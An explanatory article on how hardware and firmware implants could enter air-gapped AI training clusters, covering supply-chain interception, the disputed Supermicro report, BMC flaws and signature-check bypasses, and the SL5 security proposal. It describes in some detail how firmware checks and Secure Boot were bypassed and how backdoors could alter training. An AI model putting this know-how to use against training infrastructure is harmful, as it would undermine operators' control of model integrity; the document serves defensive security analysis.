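# Hardware and firmware implants in air-gapped AI training clusters

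## Air gaps, implants and how a training cluster works

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. Operators of classified systems and some industrial plants have long used air gaps to keep out attackers on the internet. Security planners now propose them for AI training clusters, which are groups of servers, often thousands, that work together to train a single AI model. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

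An implant is hardware or code that someone secretly adds to a device to serve a party other than the device's owner. It can be an extra chip on a circuit board or a change to the firmware, the software stored in a device that runs below the operating system. An air gap stops network traffic, but it does not remove implants already in the equipment. An implant could enter a server at the factory or during assembly, shipping or installation, before the operator seals the cluster.

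Security engineers classify harms by which of three properties an attacker violates: confidentiality, integrity or availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these properties to AI. Confidentiality means that information such as the weights and training data stays secret, and the obvious breach is theft of the weights. Integrity means that nobody has secretly altered the model, its data or the machines that train it. An attacker who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, violates integrity even if no data leaves the building. Availability means that the machines run when their owner needs them, so an attacker can violate it by disabling the cooling during a training run, without reading or changing the weights.

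Banerjee and Aarne also divide integrity attacks into model sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less reliable, and model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's aims. "Sabotage" ordinarily also covers attacks on availability, such as wrecking the cooling, so it helps to reserve "model sabotage" for damage to the model. They consider poisoned training data the main way to attack a model's integrity and give every other route, including altered hardware, a lower priority.

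### One training step

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones. The storage zone holds the data, the computing zone does the arithmetic, the management zone schedules and monitors the work, and the access zone connects the other three to users and outside networks. An air gap cuts the access zone's connection to outside networks, while the other three zones work as before.

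Training starts with data in storage. Software converts text, images and other material into tokens, small units coded as numbers. Servers read the tokens in large batches and send them to accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, most commonly graphics processors (GPUs). Each accelerator has high-bandwidth memory packaged beside it. During training this memory holds data, weights and gradients, so anything that can write to it can change any of the three.

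In the simplest arrangement, every accelerator holds a full copy of the weights and processes its own share of the batch. (Large models do not fit on one chip, so in practice a group of accelerators holds each copy.) The accelerator runs its share through the model, measures how far the predictions are from the real data, and works backwards to compute a gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the weights. Because each accelerator processes different data, N accelerators produce N different gradients, g₁ to g_N.

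The accelerators then average them:

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. It runs over fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink inside a server or rack, and over networks such as InfiniBand between racks. Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write a server's memory without going through the server's processor. The network cards use remote DMA, which extends this older technique across the network. This speeds up training, but it also means that a network card handles gradients without the main processor monitoring each transfer.

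Each accelerator then updates its copy of the weights. In the plainest form of the rule,

new weights = old weights − η · ḡ

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Real training software adds running averages of past gradients, which it must store along with the weights. Then the next batch arrives and the cycle repeats, many thousands of times over.

The two formulas show that an error's effect depends on where it enters. If one accelerator's gradient is wrong by e, the average is wrong by e/N. Every copy of the weights then moves by the same wrong amount, so comparing the copies would not reveal the error. An error that enters after the averaging, during one machine's own update, makes that machine's copy differ from all the others. This error is larger locally and easier to find if the operator compares copies.

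Small errors are also normal. Guo and Tomlinson describe a shift from the 32-bit and 64-bit numbers of scientific computing to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit formats, which save memory and power but are less precise. Every step therefore carries some rounding error, even on uncompromised hardware. Hardware faults add other errors, including silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error.

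The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and training state, to storage so that operators can restart from it after a failure. In the largest AI data centres, according to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and the failure of one server can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. The checkpoint store is a valuable target for theft, because it holds the complete weights in one place, and for tampering, because whatever it contains at the next restart is loaded into every accelerator.

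### The computers inside one server

A server looks like one computer to the researcher who uses it, but it contains many. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), an account of a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia, puts 32 GPUs and four AI servers in a standard cabinet, which comes to eight GPUs per server. Around those eight chips sit other parts that run firmware of their own. The exact set varies by manufacturer, but a typical AI server has most of these:

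- The main processors, which start from boot firmware (today usually of a type called UEFI) before any operating system loads.
- The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's board that controls the server even when its main processor is off. Administrators use it to restart machines, read temperatures and reinstall software from a distance.
- The GPUs, which contain small control processors for start-up, memory and power management.
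- The switch chips that connect the GPUs to each other.
- The network cards, often one for each GPU. Some are data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors and operating system.
- The solid-state drives, whose controllers keep track of where each block of data physically lies.
- Power supplies and fan controllers, which have simpler microcontrollers.
- In many servers, a separate security chip that stores keys and records which firmware the machine started with.

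A server with eight GPUs, eight network cards, a BMC and a few drives already has about twenty places where firmware runs. The largest site in the Help Net Security article, Project Rainier in Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. A site of that size built from eight-GPU servers would have about 59,000 servers and well over a million places where firmware runs, which is too many to inspect by hand.

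Operators rely instead on automatic checks. The main one is attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of the firmware and settings it is running. This report depends on a root of trust, the component that all later security checks assume is working correctly. If the root of trust is compromised, the device can produce a valid report listing firmware it is not running.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that an attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can switch off its memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths. They add that an attacker who can modify the chip during manufacture can install a hardware backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. Guo and Tomlinson give the BMC and UEFI their own entries in a list of threats to AI data centres, but leave the supply chain, power and cooling to a separate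 effort.

### The SL5 draft as a concrete design

"SL5" stands for Security Level 5. The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote that report, names SL5 as the highest. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, explains the scale by the attacker at each level. A system at SL1 can hold off amateurs at best. SL3 concerns organised cybercriminals or insiders, and SL5 concerns a state that has made the system a priority target. In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

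The scale grew out of a concern with stolen weights, as the title of the 2024 report suggests, and much of the later work keeps that focus. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls for protecting weights against organised crime and insiders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes up to SL5 and covers integrity as well as secrecy, with hardware links that carry data in only one direction, but it is about inference, which means running a finished model. The fullest public design for training is by Thiergart and colleagues.

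They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a draft standard, a roadmap and working prototypes among the group's planned products. Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, is a proposal and does not describe any existing cluster. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features, so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch to it within six months of deciding to.

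Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people who spend years on the task, with expertise years ahead of anything public. The operation would have a budget of up to $1 billion and could draw on a state's infrastructure and on access built up over decades. They expect such a state to want either to acquire the most capable models or to prevent a rival from having them. The draft's stated aims therefore cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, and its list of attack methods includes supply chain compromise. An adversary of this size could plausibly afford to tamper with hardware before delivery, so the draft is a useful test case here.

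The SL5 network is air-gapped in the sense that it has no connection to any external network. It may still join several sites, possibly across a continent, over long-distance links. Each link must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The Weight Enclaves sit inside it. They are separate subnetworks that contain every system with direct access to the protected weights, and training happens in them. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only software that has passed testing and carries a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other by network, and any transfer too large for the permitted rate has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make training across several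 sites infeasible, and they ask for better ideas.

The most distinctive part of the design is a limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, enforced by hardware at the boundary regardless of the software on either side. The weights of a leading model are far larger than the results researchers normally need from the enclave, so a low enough limit lets the results through but makes copying the weights impractically slow. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a rate, since it depends on the size of the model and how long an attacker can wait.

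The cap protects only large amounts of data. Thiergart pointed out in the 2025 talk that the secret behind an advance in training methods can be a couple of lines of code, which would fit under almost any limit. The cap also covers only outbound traffic. New training data still has to enter through staging areas, where automatic filters and human reviewers look for malicious content. Thiergart and colleagues call the available filters insufficient against a sophisticated adversary. Equipment also comes in, subject to inspection and supplier controls.

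The physical rules derive from ICD 705, the directive that governs secure rooms in the US intelligence community. All equipment on the SL5 network sits in "Red Zones", enclosures with radio shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices, where two cleared people must be present at all times. Racks that process protected models also have their own shielding, specified to weaken escaping signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

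According to Thiergart and colleagues, how much of ICD 705 applies depends on whether the operator wants to stop only theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage, theft of algorithms and AI systems that act on their own. An operator worried only about theft could therefore follow the draft and build a different facility from one who also feared sabotage. In either case, the draft still lists as an open question how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems shared by several Red Zones, some of which a saboteur might prefer to target. In most large facilities, computers known as the building management system (BMS) monitor and control these systems, along with access equipment.

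### The claim under examination

An implant in an air-gapped training cluster is arguably useful for sabotage or tampering but not for theft, because it can still act on the machines around it but cannot send copied data out of the cluster. Theft remains possible if the cluster has an exit path, meaning any route by which information can leave. Examples are an insider who carries data out and a covert channel, which sends data by a means not built for communication, such as radio emissions from memory.

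## How implants enter before a cluster is sealed

Several companies handle an AI server before its operator does. Typically one designs the accelerator, another manufactures it, and others assemble the boards, write the firmware, and deliver and install the finished machines. In a 2011 strategy, the US Department of Defense listed design, manufacture, service, distribution and disposal as points where a foreign power could tamper with equipment bound for the United States. The strategy is one of the classified files used in *Everybody Does It*, an Intercept article based largely on documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

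A 2012 copy of a page on Intellipedia, the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki, puts supply chain attacks first among threats to air-gapped computers. A 2009 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, predicted that the extra security on classified networks would lead adversaries to use such expensive methods. An air gap around a training cluster could have the same effect.

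The earlier an attacker alters the equipment, the more machines the change usually reaches and the harder it is to find. But an attacker in a chip factory has little control over where the chips go, while one who opens a crate addressed to a particular data centre knows whose servers are inside.

### Chip design and fabrication

The chip company's engineers have access to the design, as do the outside firms that supply design software and ready-made circuit blocks. Any of them could add hidden logic or weaken a security function, and the change would appear in every chip of that model. During fabrication, staff at the chip factory and at the plant that packages the chip with its memory also have access. Altering the factory's masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, would affect every chip made with them, while someone at the packaging plant could limit a change to certain batches.

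Customers have little chance of seeing changes made to a chip during design or manufacture. On Intellipedia, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) warned that the practical methods of the time might not detect subtle changes. It was concerned about sabotage through hardware that makes weapons fail in a crisis or secretly corrupts important data. The warning concerned what complex chips make possible, and The Intercept reports no confirmed case of a chip altered in this way.

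Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that only destructive testing against a known-good reference could fully clear a server, and that defining such a reference is "difficult to impossible". He also said that even perfect hardware can run vulnerable firmware, which he considered a much greater risk.

One dispute about this stage involves the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any. A backdoor here is a hidden way to control or enter a device, not a behaviour of a model. Neither the suspicion nor the denial is good evidence of what the chip contains. A buyer who tried to check would face FitzPatrick's problem, because only the designer has a full description of what the chip should contain.

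Buyers also have few AI hardware vendors to choose from. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), which compares existing security standards with the needs of training clusters, describes this as a weakness because it reduces buyers' leverage. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where feasible and other safeguards where the market doesn't allow it. They also want operators to negotiate security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. They mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source for some components, but private companies can use it only if they are contracting for the government.

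### Board assembly and the Supermicro dispute

Contract manufacturers solder chips, memory and connectors to circuit boards, often for several competing brands. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), the server maker Supermicro said that nearly all system providers use the same contract manufacturers. A manufacturer's workers, managers or parts suppliers could add a chip, substitute a component or load altered firmware. The change might affect a whole production run, or only one customer's boards if the attacker could identify them. An inspector can photograph an added chip and compare it with the board's design, so a large operation would leave a lot of evidence.

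In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that operatives of China's People's Liberation Army had secretly put microchips on Supermicro server motherboards during manufacture in China. The chips supposedly connected to the BMC and gave Chinese spies access to servers at more than 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources, six of them current and former senior national security officials. It later reported that a US telecommunications company had found an implant in the network connection of a Supermicro server.

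The companies denied the first report in unusually specific terms. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. It suggested that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver (a program that operates a piece of hardware) on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. Apple had judged that infection accidental. Amazon called the report untrue. According to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies.

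Supermicro then commissioned an outside review, which found no malicious hardware. In a letter to customers that December, Supermicro (2018) described tests on a representative sample of its motherboards, including the type in Bloomberg's article and boards that companies in the article had bought. Menn (2018) reported in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* that a source told Reuters the review firm was Nardello.

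A sample of this kind is better evidence against mass tampering than against a few targeted implants. Suppose that 50 of the roughly 59,000 servers at a very large site contain an implant, and that an inspector examines 500 servers at random. The chance that none of the 50 is among them is about

(1 − 500/59,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.65

The inspector would miss the implant about two times in three, even with a method that always recognises it. If all 59,000 servers contained the implant, inspecting one would be enough to find it.

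Security specialists mostly found the attack possible and the report unconvincing. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, argued that if someone had planted chips on a large scale, a photograph of one would already have appeared, and that attackers have easier and less obvious ways to put backdoors in network equipment. Two of Bloomberg's named sources, including FitzPatrick, also doubted its conclusions. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, rejected the story but told The Intercept that the attack would have worked as described. Dark Reading's *Supermicro* reported that the company's executives, by contrast, argued that the complexity of the boards makes tampering difficult or impossible.

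Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second investigation in February 2021, which Hackett (2021) discusses in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*. Supermicro (2021) replied that neither the US government nor any customer had ever contacted it about the investigations Bloomberg described, some more than ten years old. Supermicro also quoted the NSA's statement to Bloomberg that the agency "cannot confirm that this incident" or the alleged response to it ever occurred.

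The companies' own statements support some smaller points. Apple found the infected driver. Supermicro confirmed that an Intel employee had once raised a security question, which it could not verify but acted on. It also said that it had long since replaced the update site in Bloomberg's article with a more secure one, and that it had disclosed cyber incidents in 2019, which it judged harmless to its products. But the public evidence up to February 2021 did not substantiate the central claim that someone had added a chip to a motherboard, so the Supermicro case shouldn't count as a precedent for implants at the assembly stage.

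To reduce the risk at this stage, Weaver proposed that the US government design its systems so that only the main processor had to be trustworthy, and buy that processor from US factories. China could then safely make the rest. This approach fits a training cluster less well, because accelerators compute the gradients and network cards carry them. An operator worried about integrity would have to trust these parts too, or find a way to check their results.

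### Building and signing firmware

Server makers often buy their boot firmware from specialists such as American Megatrends, and components usually come with firmware from their own manufacturers. Programmers at several firms therefore have access to the code, as does anyone who controls the machines that compile it. Before release, a vendor normally signs the firmware file so that devices can check its origin. The signature shows that someone with the vendor's key approved the file, not that the code is harmless. If an attacker alters the code before the vendor signs it, the altered version gets a valid signature, and every customer who installs that release also installs the implant.

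An implant in boot firmware is attractive to attackers because it survives when the owner erases the drives and reinstalls the operating system. The US Defense Intelligence Agency considered China's ability to exploit boot firmware "a qualitative leap forward". A 2012 Intellipedia page lists boot firmware versions from American Megatrends and Phoenix Technologies as "currently compromised". The Intercept cautions that "compromised" might mean only that US spies knew of weaknesses in those versions. Both companies replied that the documents concern old technology and that boot firmware has much better protection now.

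Few cases have been confirmed, despite the concern about them. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky Lab announced that it had found malicious hard drive firmware from an advanced hacking operation known as Equation Group. Trammell Hudson, who helped discover a series of boot firmware flaws in Apple laptops, told The Intercept he was puzzled that more such attacks had not come to light. He suggested that either the industry is bad at detecting them or attackers reserve them for carefully chosen targets. An AI company's main training cluster could easily be such a target.

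### Interception in transit

The best public evidence of hardware tampering concerns equipment in transit. Freight companies, warehouse staff, customs officers and any agency that can compel their help may have access to a sealed crate for days. They could replace the firmware on any equipment inside or add a device to it, but the tampering would affect only that shipment.

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article that became public in May 2014, describes how the agency and its partners intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to targets. They diverted the shipments to a secret location, where NSA staff installed "beacon implants", then repacked the devices and sent them on. The author, who headed one of the NSA's access teams, calls these operations among the most productive carried out by the agency's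 hacking unit.

Intact packaging is weak evidence that nobody has opened a server. The journalist Glenn Greenwald wrote that NSA staff resealed the devices with a factory seal, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*. A slide from an internal NSA (2013) review describes an operation against a classified internet telephone network, which the agency listed as a traditionally inaccessible target. Analysts learned how the target bought its equipment and tracked an order to a vendor in China. They also obtained documents that helped a partner agency duplicate the original packaging, and a joint team intercepted the shipment abroad.

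These documents are strong evidence that a state can alter equipment in transit, because they come from the organisation that did it. They contain much less detail about the implants themselves. The network equipment maker Cisco reviewed the 2010 article and noted in its *Customer Recommendations* that the article gave no details of specific Cisco products or of implant techniques.

The best-described case also depended on a connection to the outside. The NSA intercepted devices bound for the internet backbone of Syria's state telecommunications company, and several months after delivery a beacon contacted the agency's servers. Staff then used the implant to explore the network, found that it also gave them access to the national mobile phone system, and began collecting subscribers' call records and locations. The device would still have arrived at an air-gapped cluster, but the beacon could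 not have contacted the NSA from there. The NSA wrote in 2007 that it used supply chain operations to reach "isolated or complex networks", though this doesn't establish that any of them were air-gapped.

Shipments of AI servers have reportedly been opened too. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they suspected were heading illegally to China. According to The Nation Thailand's version, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server supply chain knew of it. Two people said that a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves.

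Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to place trackers in its shipments. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, which doesn't rule out someone else having done so. Supermicro declined to comment on any tracking by US authorities.

A tracker that reports a location does much less than an implant that changes gradients, and nothing in the account suggests that these devices touched the servers' data. But if the sources are right, somebody placed hardware inside AI servers between the manufacturer and the customer. Another source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers, which suggests that such additions can be found, although a small firmware change would leave no comparable device to remove.

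### Delivery and installation

A supplier can be the attacker. According to Intellipedia, France's foreign intelligence service began delivering computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything those systems processed. US intelligence attributed this report to a source with indirect access, so it is weaker evidence than the NSA's accounts of its own work. Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components, though the page names no target. According to the 2009 estimate, even if the US government excluded all foreign hardware, an adversary could still work through front companies and insiders in the United States.

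Electricians, network technicians, the vendor's engineers and the operator's own staff also get access during installation. One of them could swap a single card or cable. Someone who sets up the management systems could do more, because those systems distribute firmware and settings to the rest of the site. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise there can spread across a cluster. However, installation happens on the operator's premises, where guards, cameras and a second technician can watch it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend screening key staff at outside integrators as well as the operator's own.

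### Spare parts and updates after the gap is closed

Operators have to keep bringing replacement accelerators, drives, power supplies and network cards into a cluster after sealing it, because hardware at the largest sites fails daily. If a site with 471,000 accelerators replaced just 1% of them in a year, it would bring in more than 4,700, each with its own history of fabrication, assembly and shipping. Spares may be a better target for an attacker than the original delivery, because by the time they ship, the attacker may know which cluster is running the important training job and what hardware it uses.

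An operator could buy all its spares at the start and store them inside the secure area. This would protect them from later interception, but if the original batch had been altered, the spares would be too, and the stock would eventually run out. Thiergart and colleagues ask for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, which covers replacements too, but a technician replacing a part while a training run is stopped has a reason to rush the inspection.

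Hudson pointed out that many devices never receive firmware updates after they ship, so a known flaw can remain useful to an attacker for as long as the hardware is in service. Operators who refuse updates keep such flaws, including those that researchers keep finding in BMC firmware, but installing updates brings new code across the air gap from vendors whose build systems an attacker might have entered. Apple said in 2018 that it updates all firmware before putting a server into use. That would normally overwrite firmware altered at the factory, but it wouldn't remove an extra chip, and it relies on the update being clean.

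*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a late-2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training AI models. The attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the name of a component that PyTorch's test versions needed. The installation tool gave the public library priority, so it fetched the attacker's package, which collected usernames and files and sent them out. If an operator had copied that package into an air-gapped cluster, it could not have sent the data out, but the attacker's code would still have run inside.

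Updates also let an attacker send new instructions to an implant already in place. This requires only inbound traffic, which is enough for sabotage; Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached isolated machines this way. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a US government rule that organisations should assess a system before accepting or updating it. Under that rule, they recommend testing a sample of accelerators before acceptance, partly to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware. An implant in a properly signed update would pass that test.

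## Baseboard management controllers as implant hosts

A baseboard management controller (BMC) probably has the widest reach of any small computer in a server. Administrators need a way to repair a machine that won't start, so manufacturers give the BMC its own processor, memory, flash storage and operating system, and run it on standby power. In *Lights Out*, a conference talk on BMC security, Moore (2026) describes it as a separate machine attached to the server. It starts before the server does and stops only when someone cuts the mains power. Dell sells its version as iDRAC and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) as iLO. Nvidia's DGX H100 AI server also uses one.

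### What a BMC can reach

A BMC can remotely turn the server on and off, display its screen and send it keystrokes. It can present a file to the server as a USB drive and boot the server from that file. It can also change boot settings and replace the boot firmware. Some models can limit the main processor's power or slow its memory. Code running on a BMC could probably also detect from power draw and fan speeds when the server was under heavy load.

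These are ordinary product features, so an attacker who controls the BMC can use them without finding another flaw. On Dell servers, for example, the BMC supplies small disk volumes when the machine starts, and the main processor runs the code on them before the operating system loads. Moore points out that a compromised BMC has the same ability.

BMCs' access to the server's memory varies more. *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (Schneier on Security, 2013) notes that the specification for IPMI, a protocol administrators commonly use to reach BMCs, allows a BMC "full access to system memory and I/O space". In 2019 researchers used an HPE BMC to read encryption keys from the memory of a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. In a second set of slides, also titled *Lights Out*, Moore describes more difficulty with BMC chips from ASPEED, a major supplier. Some can reach only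 the lowest 4 gigabytes of memory, and one newer route can write to memory but not read it. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can access, can also block BMCs, as it can DPUs.

None of these demonstrations reached the weights and gradients in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory, but a BMC has an indirect route to them. If it can control which operating system the server boots, it can control the software that loads the data and launches the training job.

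An implant in a BMC, like one in boot firmware, survives reinstalling the operating system and replacing the server's drives, because its code is on the BMC's own flash chip. A firmware update should overwrite the implant, but the BMC normally installs the update itself and reports its own version number, so the implant could fake both. Attestation of the BMC is therefore convincing only if a component outside the implant's control measures the flash.

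### Nvidia's attack on its own supplier's firmware

To test how much control an attacker could gain through a BMC, Nvidia's offensive security team reverse-engineered firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes the 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits from this research, which the team presented in 2023. One flaw let the team take over the BMC during a login attempt, before it had checked a password. The firmware also lacked several protections against memory attacks that are standard on modern computers.

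The team then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's start-up settings and gain access to its operating system without a password. This worked partly because Secure Boot was off. This boot firmware feature blocks operating system loaders without a valid signature.

The team also used the BMC to disable the host's Secure Boot. It could do this because the BMC had read and write access to the flash chip that holds the host's boot firmware and its settings. Nvidia emphasises that the team tested this on a real system. Operators therefore may not be able to rely on Secure Boot to protect a server from its BMC.

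AMI patched the flaws that Nvidia reported. The patches make it harder for an outsider to take over the BMC, but they offer less protection against an implant that is already in the BMC when the server arrives. BMCs need some access to the host's firmware storage to install updates, and an implant would have the same access.

### Supermicro's repeated fixes

A BMC normally checks the signature on new firmware before installing it. It computes a digest, a short number that depends on every bit of the signed content, and checks it against the vendor's signature. On several Supermicro boards, the firmware file itself contained the list of parts to include in the digest. An attacker could alter that list so that the check covered the original signed content but missed the attacker's code.

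Nvidia's team found the first flaw of this kind, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), written for the firmware security company Binarly, showed how to bypass the fix and described a similar flaw on another board. Supermicro fixed both problems, but Ivanov bypassed those fixes too in *Have you patched?* (2026). The CVE numbers below identify the flaws in a public catalogue.

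| Flaw | Board tested | Made public | Outcome of Supermicro's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | X12STW-F | January 2025 | Binarly bypassed it |
| CVE-2025-7937 | X12STW-F | September 2025 | Binarly bypassed it |
| CVE-2025-6198 | X13SEM-F | September 2025 | Binarly bypassed it |
| CVE-2025-12006 | X12STW-F | January 2026 | Binarly judged it effective |
| CVE-2025-12007 | X13SEM-F | January 2026 | Binarly judged it effective |

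In each case Binarly's altered firmware passed the signature check and ran when the BMC restarted. The X13SEM-F also has a root of trust, which should catch altered BMC code at start-up, but it checked only the bootloader, the first program to run. Binarly had changed the kernel, the core of the operating system, which loads next, so the root of trust didn't catch the changes.

This gap matters if someone intercepts the server in transit. They could open it and try to write directly to the flash chip, which would bypass the update check. The start-up check would then be the main obstacle, and on this board it didn't cover the kernel. This is an inference from Binarly's results, because Binarly tested only altered updates and not this physical route.

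The attacks require administrator access to the BMC or an administrator who installs the altered file. Binarly's advisory on CVE-2025-12007, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, lists high privileges as a condition. This is a serious obstacle for a stranger on the internet, but technicians who configure servers before delivery would normally have that access. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing whether accelerators reject unsigned firmware. The same test could mislead with these BMCs, because a board could reject a plainly unsigned file and still accept one that exploited the flaw.

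Ivanov examined the January 2026 patches and concluded that they fixed the problem, with two reservations. Supermicro had not replaced the keys it uses to sign firmware. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system rather than in the protected environment that did the earlier checking, so an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them.

### Flaws that attackers used, and an implant that someone found

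Nvidia and Binarly demonstrated what an attacker could do, but they did not find an attacker's code in anyone's servers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed two of the Supermicro flaws and recorded exploitation as "none" for both. Its assessment of CVE-2025-6198 appears in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025). The entry for CVE-2025-7937 in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) dates CISA's assessment to 20 September 2025, only days after the flaw became public, so that assessment is weak evidence about later exploitation.

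There is better evidence that attackers have used a different flaw, CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. It lets an attacker who can reach a BMC over the network gain full administrative control without a password. CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue.

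CISA's notice did not name the attackers or victims, or describe what the attackers did after getting in. They could have installed implants, but the notice doesn't establish that they did. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, lists what the access would allow rather than what investigators found. Its list includes altered firmware, voltage commands that permanently damage the hardware, and endless restarts that operators cannot stop remotely.

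The best public example of an actual BMC implant is iLOBleed. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported finding it in iLO 4, an older HPE controller. Security Affairs quotes the company as saying it believed this was the first report of real-world malware in iLO firmware, and dates the implant's use to 2020. According to Hulshof in *DIVD-2021-00039*, a case file of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, the implant blocked firmware updates by simulating a successful upgrade on the BMC's web page. Hulshof adds that the attackers failed to copy the latest version of the page, a mistake that an alert administrator might notice.

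iLOBleed erased the server's disks. The attackers set it to repeat the erasure at intervals, as The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* describes, and Amnpardaz suspected that they wanted to destroy the data again after an administrator reinstalled the system. An air gap would not have stopped this once the implant was in place.

This case has limits as a precedent. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* notes that Amnpardaz indicated targets in Iran but gave no other information about victims, and nobody has established who was responsible. HPE (2022) responded that the vulnerability affected iLO 4 but not iLO 5, and that it had released a fix in 2017. The known damage was also limited to erased disks, which are obvious to the operator, whereas an attacker who wanted to alter a model would need to do so unnoticed.

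### How many controllers are vulnerable

Moore's 2026 survey gives a sense of how common exploitable BMCs are. He studied firmware from 40 vendors, confirmed 123 flaws and scanned both the public internet and a sample of internal company networks. The proportion of devices that an attacker could enter without a password was:

| | Devices | Using flaws known before | Including Moore's new findings |
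|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet | 125,430 | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Internal networks | 130,448 | 8.3% | 29.2% |

Most of the 123 flaws require a valid login, but the increases come largely from a few that do not and that an attacker can combine with others to gain more control. In other slides, Moore also counts default and weak passwords, which gives a rise from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% internally. The public totals include suspected decoys set up by security researchers, which were about 22% of the responding systems in the main internet scan, so the rate among real devices would be higher.

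The IPMI specification requires a BMC to send data derived from a user's password before that user has logged in. An attacker can collect this data and test guesses on another computer without triggering a lockout. Moore collected such data from 47.4% of the internal devices. Vendors can't remove this weakness without departing from the specification, so operators have to disable IPMI or choose passwords that are very hard to guess.

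The internal sample is the better comparison for an air-gapped cluster, but still a loose one. It came from customers of runZero, the security company Moore co-founded, and their networks contain many older servers. An AI company preparing for attacks by states would presumably take more care. But Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that some affected devices control a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and have a web login with no password. New hardware can also be vulnerable. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's website, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, the open-source firmware that Nvidia and some large cloud companies use.

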